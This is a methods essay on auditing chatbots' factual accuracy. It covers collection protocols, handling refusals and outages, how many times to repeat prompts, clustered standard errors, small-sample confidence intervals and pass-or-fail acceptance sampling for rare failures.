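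An auditor can't correct an API score by subtracting 3.4 points, because the gap varies with the model and the subject. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked 50 health questions three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were longer than the API's (377 words against 268), easier to read and more heavily formatted. With GPT-5.4, they were harder to read and less formatted than the API's. The medical content differed less. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API than in the consumer product, although one might expect the consumer product to have stricter safeguards.

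An API result therefore describes a named model under recorded settings. It can support the statement "GPT-5.4 got 10% of our questions wrong through the API, with search off", but the claim "ChatGPT misinforms one voter in ten" needs answers from ChatGPT itself. A consumer-interface result describes what one type of account received in one place over certain dates, and it gives little evidence about which part of the product caused an error. The public-information audit measures what people are told, so it uses the consumer interface. An auditor without the budget to use the consumer interface for every prompt could send the whole panel through the API and a random subset through the consumer interface, to measure the gap in each round.

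### Types of audit and the law

Sandvig and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, sorted audits of internet platforms into five types:

- In a code audit, researchers read the program.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they saw, or collect it with the users' consent.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to the platform.
- In a sock-puppet audit, software poses as users, usually through invented accounts.
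- In a crowdsourced audit, hired people or volunteers do the asking.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, counts the API audit as a separate method. The public-information audit is a simple sock-puppet audit, in which software types questions into accounts set up for the purpose. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) went further in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, building online profiles that a website would associate with a particular demographic group and setting out how to verify them. A chatbot auditor who wants to study memory could similarly give accounts a history and check that the chatbot has stored it before asking the audit questions.

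Vendors' terms of service may forbid automated use of the consumer interface, even for research. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues worried mostly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, and favoured crowdsourcing partly because a person using a website is unlikely to violate that law. The US Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but a vendor can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Pu and colleagues see no way for independent researchers to audit the consumer product at scale, and want regulators to make developers provide one. For now, an auditor should get legal advice before automating anything, or pay people to enter the prompts by hand.

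### The protocol for a round

The auditor first fixes and records the account type, location and settings. Wang and colleagues rotated among several accounts per vendor, all on the same subscription and network. When they compared three accounts per vendor on 200 questions, they found no reliable differences in accuracy. Paid and free accounts may give access to different models, so the auditor should use the type specified in the estimand. Memory, chat history and custom instructions should be off.

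Search should be on if the estimand is about ordinary use and search is the product's default, and off if the auditor wants to isolate the model. Some products don't offer the choice. Wang and colleagues couldn't switch search off in Gemini, so they began each Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. Auditors should record such an instruction as part of the prompt.

The auditor starts a new conversation for each repeat and selects the model again. The auditor also shuffles the order of the prompts in every round and runs the three repeats of a prompt on different days and at different hours. If the repeats run one after another, the same busy server or brief fault may affect all three.

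Entering and copying text can also cause errors. One interface turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so Wang and colleagues had their software type them instead. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction that GPT-5.4 displayed above its answer. Saving the whole page avoids this problem and lets the auditor extract the text again later.

For every request, the log should contain:

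- the exact prompt and the number of the repeat
- the times of sending and completion, with the time zone
- the account, location and settings
- the model name that the service displayed
- the full answer, with any links
- every error message and retry

The displayed model name doesn't prove which model answered, but a change in the name is useful evidence. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026), which describes software that extracts results from physics papers, reports adding a check of the model's identity after an unnoticed substitution affected a benchmark. A product can also switch modes by itself. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health mode for all 50 of their questions, but it did not activate for eight, all of which were about somebody else's health.

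### Refusals, outages and broken answers

The auditor needs rules for handling failures before the round begins, because an answer that looks odd is tempting to retry. Wang and colleagues refreshed the page once if nothing appeared within 90 seconds, and resubmitted the prompt in a new conversation if the answer was still unfinished after ten minutes. They kept refusals as answers and did not retry them.

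Unlike a refusal, an outage is not a response from the chatbot, so it gives no evidence about the accuracy of its answers. Suppose the service fails for part of a week and 60 of the 1,200 requests in the public-information audit return an error page. If the scoring software marks those pages as wrong answers, the measured error rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, almost the 15% that the audit is designed to detect. Bugs and instabilities at API providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

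Dropping refusals distorts the result in the other direction. If a chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong and an update makes it refuse half of those, 5% of its answers are now refusals and 5% are errors. An auditor who deletes the refusals reports that the error rate fell from 10% to 5.3%, although users whose questions were refused still lack the information. It is safer to report wrong answers, refusals and missing answers as separate shares of all 1,200 requests.

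### How mistakes in collection show up

Repeats of a prompt should sometimes produce different answers. In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) asked Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. The answers varied enough that users could encounter false claims by chance. More recent chatbots are fairly consistent on questions with fixed answers. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, when a question was asked twice in the consumer interface, the answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, the figure was only 77.5%.

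The public-information audit has a within-prompt variance of 0.03. Two repeats disagree with probability 2 × 0.03 = 6%, and three repeats include both right and wrong answers with probability 3 × 0.03 = 9%. In a normal week, about 36 of the 400 prompts should have such mixed answers. If only five do, something is probably making the repeats alike. The service or the auditor's own software may be using a cache, which returns stored answers instead of generating new ones. The 1,200 answers then hold only as much information as 400, and the standard error for the population is 1.5 points instead of 1.3. The auditor can also compare citations. Pu and colleagues found that two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question, collected by the same route, shared only about 17% to 18% of the web pages they cited between them, so three identical lists of links would be suspicious.

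| Mistake | Likely sign in the data |
|---|---|
| A cache supplies the answers | Repeats match word for word |
| Memory is on | Later repeats resemble the first one or mention earlier questions |
| Prompts run in a fixed order | An outage or an update in mid-round affects only some topics |
| Locations get mixed up | Some answers give another state's rules |
| Search turns on or off | Links suddenly appear or disappear |
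| The software saves pages too early | More answers are short and end in mid-sentence |
| Error pages count as answers | Identical short texts cluster within a few minutes |

### The hour of the day

If every round runs on Monday at 9 a.m., the audit measures the chatbot only on Monday mornings. The chatbot would look consistently worse, or better, than it is overall if the vendor switches to a lighter model at busy hours. If the auditor later moved the round to Saturday night, a change in answers caused by different traffic could be mistaken for drift.

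It is uncertain how much the time of day matters in practice. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent a pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, and they advise researchers to collect data over whole weeks. But their figures give reason to doubt this result. Single-answer scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give the ten-answer averages a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The paper's figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves little for any rhythm to explain. They also tested almost 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four should have appeared significant by chance, and the paper reports six.

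Wang and colleagues found that the hour of collection had almost no effect on correctness in about 50,000 timestamped answers. For each of the seven systems, the hour explained at most 0.11% of the variation in correctness after they accounted for the question and the route.

Spreading the requests is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort. The public-information audit can send about 171 prompts a day at random hours, seven days a week, which keeps the mix of weekdays the same in every round. This is also a modest load for the vendor. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts in three hours, a pace at which 1,200 prompts would take a full day. The drawback is that if the model is updated partway through a round, the round will contain answers from before and after the update, and the auditor will need the timestamps to separate them.

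Subscription limits can make a round take longer than the auditor intended. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that testing Anthropic's models took a couple of days because the testers' subscription ran out of credits partway through.

### Hourly, daily or weekly

DailyBench, a 2025 project by Jacob Phillips, ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues recount that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. At the same price per run, testing each model once a week would have cost $1.25 a week, so the roughly $200 spent would have paid for about three years. The weekly timetable would have shown more about whether the models got worse over a year.

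For the public-information audit, a full round through an API would cost about $7, assuming 500 tokens per answer and a price of $12 per million output tokens. Weekly rounds would cost about $375 a year and hourly rounds about $63,000, not counting scoring. Models that reason at length or search the web would cost more. In the consumer interface, the main expenses are subscriptions and the labor of logging in and repairing the collection software.

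Frequent checks make sense when they are small. In a 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of an hourly check with five short prompts at $0.52 per endpoint per year. Such a check can show that something changed, but not whether the answers got worse. *AI drift detection*, a page from the commercial tracker AI Stupid Level, describes a mixed timetable with a small hourly probe, coding tests every four hours, and reasoning and tool-use tests once a day. An outside auditor could do this on a smaller scale, with a few prompts a day, the full panel once a week, and an extra round when the answers to the daily prompts look unusual.

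Daily measurements can also help to date a change. During a trial run in July 2026, *GardenBench* (2026), a deliberately cheap daily test, recorded a fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance from July 26 to 27. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after its release. Those changes may have caused the fall, but it was small and the trial lasted only nine days, so it could also have been chance.

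### When the vendor recognises the audit

A vendor could recognise an audit and treat it differently from ordinary use. An audit that sends the same 400 questions every week, from accounts that never ask anything else, would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could give consistent answers only to the monitoring prompts, or serve them from a cache. They add that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being found out would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Vendors can also make monitoring harder through changes that don't target auditors. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, which made checks based on a single token more expensive there.

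An auditor can reduce the risk of special treatment by not announcing the dates of rounds, varying the times, and using prompts that read like ordinary questions. The fresh prompts used to test for leakage can also help reveal special treatment, because it too would make the chatbot do better on the panel than on new prompts. Volunteers can send some of the panel's prompts from their own accounts as a further comparison, although their stored memories and settings may also change the answers.

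Wang and colleagues tested for one form of special treatment, whether a service handles isolated, test-like questions differently from questions in a longer session. They found no significant difference for Claude Haiku or ChatGPT Instant. The test could have missed special treatment by a vendor that recognised the auditor's accounts, because the researchers sent both sets of questions.

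## How many times to ask each question

With a budget of 1,200 answers, an auditor could ask 1,200 prompts once, 400 prompts three times or 12 prompts a hundred times. Each option costs about the same, but the auditor would learn very little about a chatbot's general error rate from 12 prompts. How much repeats help depends on how much the prompts differ.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the chatbot in the public-information audit always gets 336 of the 400 prompts right, always gets 16 wrong, and gets the other 48 wrong at random half the time. On average, one pass through the panel produces 16 + 24 = 40 errors, a true error rate of 10%. Error rates vary more across real prompts, but this simplified panel has the right variances and makes them easy to see.

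Let p be the chance that the chatbot gets a particular prompt wrong, so p is 0, 1 or 0.5. The between-prompt variance is the average squared distance of p from its mean of 0.1:

(336 × 0.1² + 16 × 0.9² + 48 × 0.4²) / 400 = 0.06

A single answer to a prompt has variance p(1 − p), and the within-prompt variance is the average of this over all 400 prompts. Only the 48 coin-toss prompts contribute, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average is 48 × 0.25 / 400 = 0.03. Adding the between-prompt variance of 0.06 gives 0.09, the variance of one answer to one randomly chosen prompt.

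Now the auditor asks each prompt R times and records the share of wrong answers. Averaging R independent answers divides their variance by R, so a prompt's share varies around its own p with an average variance of within/R. The prompts also differ in p, and repeats do nothing about that. The shares of randomly drawn prompts therefore have a variance of between + within/R. The audit's error rate is the average of N such shares, which divides the variance by N:

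variance of the error rate = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / R) / N

With 400 prompts and three repeats, the variance is (0.06 + 0.01) / 400 = 0.000175, so the standard error for the population of prompts is 1.32 percentage points. For the fixed list, the between-prompt term (0.06) drops out, and the standard error is 0.50 points.

The auditor doesn't know p for any prompt but can estimate both variances from the repeats. On the simplified panel with three repeats, about 342 prompts would have no wrong answers, 18 would have one, 18 would have two and 22 would have three. To estimate the within-prompt variance for any R, the auditor takes each prompt's share of wrong answers, averages share × (1 − share) over the prompts and multiplies by R/(R − 1). With three repeats, this equals one third of the fraction of prompts with mixed answers, or (36/400)/3 = 0.03. The variance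 of the 400 shares is 0.07, and subtracting 0.03/3 leaves 0.06 for the between-prompt variance.

The coin-toss prompts make up 12% of the panel, and asking one of them twice produces different answers half the time. This accounts for the 6% of cases across the whole panel in which two askings differ.

The formula assumes that repeats of the same prompt are independent and that results for different prompts are also independent. A cache that returns a stored answer violates the first assumption, and a service-wide problem that affects many prompts at once violates the second.

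### Why 1,200 answers count as about 500

Treating all 1,200 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.09/1,200) = 0.87 points, which would be correct for 1,200 different prompts asked once each. For 400 prompts asked three times each, it is too small for the population of prompts and too large for the fixed list.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the repeats of a prompt are. It is the between-prompt variance as a share of the total, here 0.06/0.09 = 0.67. At 0, a repeat is worth as much as a new prompt. At 1, it only duplicates the first answer. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, multiply the variance by a *design effect*:

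design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation

The design effect here is 1 + 2 × 0.67 ≈ 2.33, so the 1,200 answers give about as much information as 514 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.33 ≈ 1.53, from 0.87 points to 1.32.

An auditor can get the same result without estimating the two variances separately, by calculating each prompt's share of wrong answers, taking the standard deviation of the 400 shares and dividing it by √400. This is a clustered standard error, in which each prompt forms a cluster of answers. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, credit Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with deriving clustered standard errors for tests of language models. Clusters can also be larger than a prompt. If an auditor picks 40 states at random and writes ten questions about each one's voting rules, the clusters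 should be the 40 states, because a chatbot with outdated information on a state may get several of that state's questions wrong.

### The ceiling on repetition

| Repeats per prompt | Answers per round | Standard error, population | Standard error, these 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.50 points | 0.87 points |
| 2 | 800 | 1.37 points | 0.61 points |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.32 points | 0.50 points |
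| 5 | 2,000 | 1.28 points | 0.39 points |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1.25 points | 0.27 points |
| Unlimited | | 1.22 points | 0 |

Repeats can reduce the variance of the population estimate by a factor of at most 1 + (within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance), which is 1.5 here. Asking each prompt three times instead of once narrows the confidence interval by 12%, and even infinitely many repeats would narrow it by only 18%. Tripling the number of prompts would narrow it by 42%. If the estimate covers only the fixed list of prompts, repeats can narrow the interval without limit.

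Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling for 16 models on programming problems. They took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and gave each problem to every model five times under each of two sets of instructions. LeetCode's software ran the programs and scored them as pass or fail. They excluded one problem because GPT-4.1 had returned no answers to it under one set of instructions, which left 99 problems and 15,840 scored runs. Two models ran under inconsistent settings, so the medians cover the other 14.

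The median ceiling was 1.34, which means that unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by 14%. Qwen-Turbo had the lowest ceiling, at 1.05, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 1.71. Repeats helped so little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

Pooling the runs made the intervals 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on the 99 problems tested. For new problems, the design effect predicts a similar factor of 1.99, based on the median intraclass correlation of 0.74. GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its runs, and its pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the 99 tested. In simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals,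 the results could not show which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

A chatbot audit could have a higher ceiling, because Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which keeps repeated answers fairly alike, and most of their problems were either easy or too hard for a given model. For the consumer chatbots that Wang and colleagues tested, the average rate of agreement between two askings implies a within-prompt variance of 0.026, close to the public-information audit's 0.03. But the rate for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande implies a variance of 0.11.

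A pilot is therefore worth running, and Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three repeats. This gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. When they estimated it from two or three runs on half the problems and checked it against the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large given that the median ceiling is only 0.34 above the minimum of 1.

### When repeats are worth their cost

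If new prompts were free, the auditor should ask each one once and spend the whole budget on more prompts. But somebody has to find each question, check its wording and research the correct answer. With a fixed budget, a higher R means a lower N, and the auditor wants to minimise

(between + within/R) × (cost per prompt + R × cost per answer)

Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with R, between × cost per answer × R, and one that shrinks, within × cost per prompt / R. The total is smallest where these are equal:

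R* = √(within × cost per prompt / (between × cost per answer))

Suppose a prompt costs 20 times as much as collecting and scoring an answer. Then R* = √(0.03 × 20 / (0.06 × 1)) = √10, or about 3. Using a different number of repeats does little harm. For the price of asking 400 prompts three times each, the auditor could ask 438 prompts once or 307 prompts ten times each, and either choice would give a standard error only 8% larger than three repeats would. On the LeetCode data, five repeats would be optimal if a problem cost about 88 times as much as an answer.

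In a weekly audit, the cost of preparing a prompt should be spread over the rounds in which it is used. A prompt that costs 20 to prepare and stays in the panel for 20 weeks costs only 1 a week, and R* falls to 0.7. It would then be better to ask more prompts once each, unless the auditor has to research the correct answers again every week, as with rules that keep changing. Cost alone is therefore a weak argument for three repeats in a long-running panel. Zhou and colleagues found that the decisive reason to repeat was to estimate the two variances separately, which is impossible with single answers. An auditor could do that by repeating only some of the prompts.

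### Twenty-two questions for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, chose few questions and many repeats for its 2026 benchmark, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

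Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, more than a round of the public-information audit. If the two variances were the same as in that audit, the standard error for the population of questions would be √((0.06 + 0.03/70) / 22), or 5.2 percentage points. A measured error rate of 10% would then be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The standard error would be 6.4 points after a single day, and asking the same questions daily for another year would leave it at 5.2. Pooling the 1,540 answers as if they were independent would give 0.8 points, which is far too small. By the cost rule, 70 repeats would be the best way to estimate an overall error rate only if a question cost 9,800 times as much as an answer. Even 5.2 points is optimistic, because the calculation assumes a random sample of questions.

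Most claims in Full Fact's first report stay within these limits. Full Fact calls the overall picture mixed and refers to "the questions we tested". It lists specific weaknesses, such as outdated figures presented as current and rules from one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. The project's larger ambition, described in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, is an independent assessment of which AI tools the public can trust. That would take many more than 22 questions.

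Daily repeats suit the consistency criterion much better. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once in 50 askings, three repeats have a 6% chance of catching the error and 70 repeats have a 76% chance. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Google DeepMind's new test, Humanity's First Exam, also measures consistency, as the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The estimand for such a score should specify the number of repeats, because a model asked more often has more chances to make an error.

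### The same panel or fresh prompts

If the auditor uses the same panel of prompts in both weeks, between-prompt variance cancels when one week's result is subtracted from the other's, because a panel that happens to contain hard prompts is equally hard both times. (Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts has a similar advantage.) Only the noise from the repeats remains, once for each week, so the standard error of the change is √(2 × 0.03/1,200) = 0.71 points. If the auditor draws 400 fresh prompts every week, the standard error is √(2 × 0.07/400) = 1.87 points.

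A test has 80% power when the true change is about 2.8 standard errors. The auditor raises an alarm when the measured change exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false alarms at 5%. The true change must be 0.84 standard errors above that limit for the measured change to exceed it 80% of the time. The smallest change the auditor can detect with 80% power is therefore about 2.0 points with the same panel and 5.2 points with fresh prompts. Detecting a 2.0-point change with fresh prompts would take 2,800 of them every week, each asked three times. Under the audit's plan, the smallest rise that matters is from 10% to 15%. The auditor would almost always detect that rise with the panel, but would have slightly less than 80% power with fresh prompts.

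The 0.71 points apply to the change on these 400 prompts. They apply to all questions of this kind only if the change affects every prompt about equally, and real updates often don't. Suppose 5% of all questions are about one benefit, and the chatbot used to answer them correctly. An update makes it give outdated answers to those questions and changes nothing else. The true error rate rises by 5 points, but the rise on the panel depends on how many of those questions the panel includes. The expected number is 20, but it could easily be 12 or 28.

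The change now varies from prompt to prompt, with a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Adding the noise from the repeats, 2 × 0.03/3 = 0.02, gives a standard error of √(0.0675/400) = 1.30 points for the population. Using fresh prompts would still give a larger standard error, about 2.1 points.

The auditor can estimate this larger standard error by calculating how much each prompt's share of wrong answers changed and dividing the standard deviation of the 400 changes by √400. The auditor needs it for a public statement about how much the overall error rate rose, but the smaller standard error is right for deciding whether the answers to the panel have changed at all.

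### Wording and judges

Repeating a question doesn't correct for wording that makes it harder or a judge (the person or model that scores the answers) that is too strict, because every repeat uses the same wording and usually the same judge. Adding prompts helps less the more widely they share the problem. If the auditor draws a separate wording for each question, the wording effects are part of the between-prompt variance, and their influence on the overall result shrinks as the number of prompts, N, grows. But an instruction that opens every prompt, or a judge who scores every answer, can shift the whole result, and adding prompts or repeats won't remove that shift.

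*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much wording, judges and questions each contribute to the variance of a final score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key rather than a judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and wording 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off. Messing excluded this wording. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%, so the 2.7% figure depends on which wordings are considered versions of the same question.

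On AILuminate, a safety test in which three models acted as judges, disagreements involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance, and wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. About 94% of the answers were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the rest. The test used only 36 prompts, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere, but the contrast with MMLU is large.

Further repeats helped little on either test. On AILuminate, using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the simplest design. On MMLU, Messing compared asking each question three times with spending the same budget first on more questions and then on more wordings. The repeated design had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error.

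Collecting more data can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The target was the average over all the judges and wordings in the study, but each interval was based on only one judge and one wording. With 100 comparisons, the 95% intervals were reasonably reliable. With 2,000, they contained the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a value shifted by the choice of judge and wording.

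Some published intervals leave out even the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, calculates its intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and between the software set-ups that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Intervals based only on reruns are valid for a fixed list of questions under fixed conditions. Messing advises readers to treat them as a lower bound on the uncertainty, which is right for any broader claim.

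If the auditor of the public-information service draws a wording at random for each question, the standard error of 1.32 points already includes the effect of wording, but not a judge's tendency to mark every answer too harshly.

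## Error bounds for one round and pass-or-fail rules for rare failures

For a 10% error rate on 400 prompts, two standard errors on either side of the estimate make a good 95% interval. This method works poorly for a small group of prompts or a rare kind of failure. Suppose an auditor asks 40 different questions about postal voting, once each, and the chatbot gets 2 wrong. The estimated rate is 5% and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/40), or 3.4 points. The textbook interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, although an error rate can't be negative. In samples of 14 or more, the lower end of the interval is below zero whenever there are one, two or three errors. With no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, but 40 correct answers don't prove that the chatbot never makes a mistake.

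### Three intervals for small samples

The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which in a small sample may be far from the true one. The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, tries every possible true rate instead. For each one it calculates the standard error that this rate would imply, and it keeps the rate if the observed 5% lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the true rate were 16.5%, the standard error would be 5.9 points, and 5% would lie just 1.96 standard errors below it, so 16.5% is the upper end. The lower end is 1.4%. For an observed rate p̂ from n answers, with z = 1.96, the two ends are

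(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The *exact interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible error counts. When an audit finds 2 errors, the upper end is the error rate at which the chance of 2 or fewer errors would be 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of 2 or more would be 2.5%. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

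A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, then after k errors in n answers the rate follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The distribution also gives the probability that the rate exceeds a given limit. After 2 errors in 40 answers, for example, there is a 21% chance that the true rate is above 10%, given that prior.

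| Interval | 2 errors in 40 | No errors in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Exact | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 1.5% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every size, but the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers thousands of times, did not.

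The simulations used true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the problem is much worse near either end of that range. If a chatbot fails 1% of the time, 37% of samples of 100 answers contain no failures, and the textbook interval for those samples has zero width. As a result, the textbook interval covers the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues advise against the textbook interval below "a few hundred" data points in their paper's title, but they give no fixed cut-off because the number of answers needed depends on the case. They recommend the better intervals at every sample size, since these perform no worse on large samples. For 44 errors in 400 independent answers, the Wilson interval is 8.3% to 14.4%, and the textbook interval is 7.9% to 14.1%.

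The Wilson interval is a sensible default for independent answers. The exact interval suits a contract or regulation that requires at least 95% coverage. Bayesian intervals are most useful when answers come in groups, or when the auditor has earlier evidence and is willing to defend it as a prior.

With repeated prompts, the auditor should enter the effective number of answers in the formula, which is 514 for the public-information audit, not 1,200. This correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated small tests with several questions about each text, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each text gave correct coverage. Simple and clustered standard errors did not. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for models of this kind, in which each group's estimate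 draws partly on the other groups' results. The software is designed for evaluations that may have 20 or fewer data points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how grouping questions affects confidence intervals on a test of school mathematics. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates differ. Widening the intervals with an intraclass correlation from a pilot on other questions brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. An auditor whose prompts cover only a few topics could likewise take the intraclass correlation from earlier audits.

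### When no failures appear

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean answers to 300 different prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. (The table's bounds for 40 clean answers are higher than 3/40 because those intervals reserve half of the 5% for the lower end.)

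Suppose the 300 clean answers come from 100 prompts asked three times each, with an intraclass correlation of 2/3. The design effect is 2.33, so the answers are equivalent to about 129 independent answers, and the bound rises to 2.3%. The intraclass correlation can't be estimated from a clean result, so it must come from another source, and rare failures may cluster within prompts more than ordinary errors do. The cautious choice is to count only the prompts and ignore the repeats, which gives a bound of 3/100, or 3%.

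By this cautious count, a week without a serious failure in the public-information audit shows only that the rate of serious failures is below 3/400, or 0.75%. Up to one answer in 133 could still cause someone to lose a vote or a benefit. Another 50 weeks without a serious failure would not lower the bound if the panel stayed the same.

A Bayesian bound depends heavily on the prior when an audit finds no failures. After 300 clean answers, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives an upper bound of about 1%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.6%. Auditors should publish the prior with the bound.

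### Pass-or-fail rules

A regulator may need a decision more than an estimate, but a threshold alone is a poor basis for deciding. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% limit and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky, when chance alone could produce the difference. *Acceptance sampling*, a method from factory inspection, accounts for chance in the decision rule. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, its goal is to make sure that output conforms to requirements, without estimating the quality of the lot (the batch being inspected).

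A plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The inspector tests n items and passes the lot if no more than c of them are faulty. For a chatbot, n is the number of different prompts, each asked once, and c is the most failures the service can have and still pass. The chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 to c failures. Plotting this chance against the true failure rate gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. The table gives five points on this curve for two plans.

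| True failure rate | Chance of passing, n = 300, c = 0 | Chance of passing, n = 532, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Suppose the regulator considers a failure rate of 0.1% acceptable and 1% unacceptable. The *vendor's risk* is the chance that an acceptable service fails the test. The *public's risk* is the chance that an unacceptable one passes. Factory inspectors call these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. With 300 prompts and no failures allowed, the public's risk is 5%, but the vendor's risk is 26%. With 532 prompts and up to two failures allowed, the vendor's risk falls to 2%, but the public's risk rises to 10%. With 628 prompts and up to two failures allowed, the public's risk is 5% and the vendor's risk is below 3%.

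A rule that allows no failures needs the fewest prompts, but it can fail good services. To pass the 300-prompt plan 95% of the time, a service could fail no more than once in about 5,800 answers.

European rules for measuring instruments, which fix two points on the curve at 1% and 7% faulty instruments, have the same problem. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) points out that the prevailing interpretation requires a lot with 1% faulty instruments to have *more* than a 5% chance of rejection. It argues for capping both the risk of rejecting a lot at 1% and the risk of accepting one at 7% at 5%. In an example from *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021), the prevailing interpretation permits a plan that allows no faults and rejects over a third of lots with 1% faulty instruments. A plan that tests 82 instruments and allows up to two faults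 rejects 2.8% of such lots.

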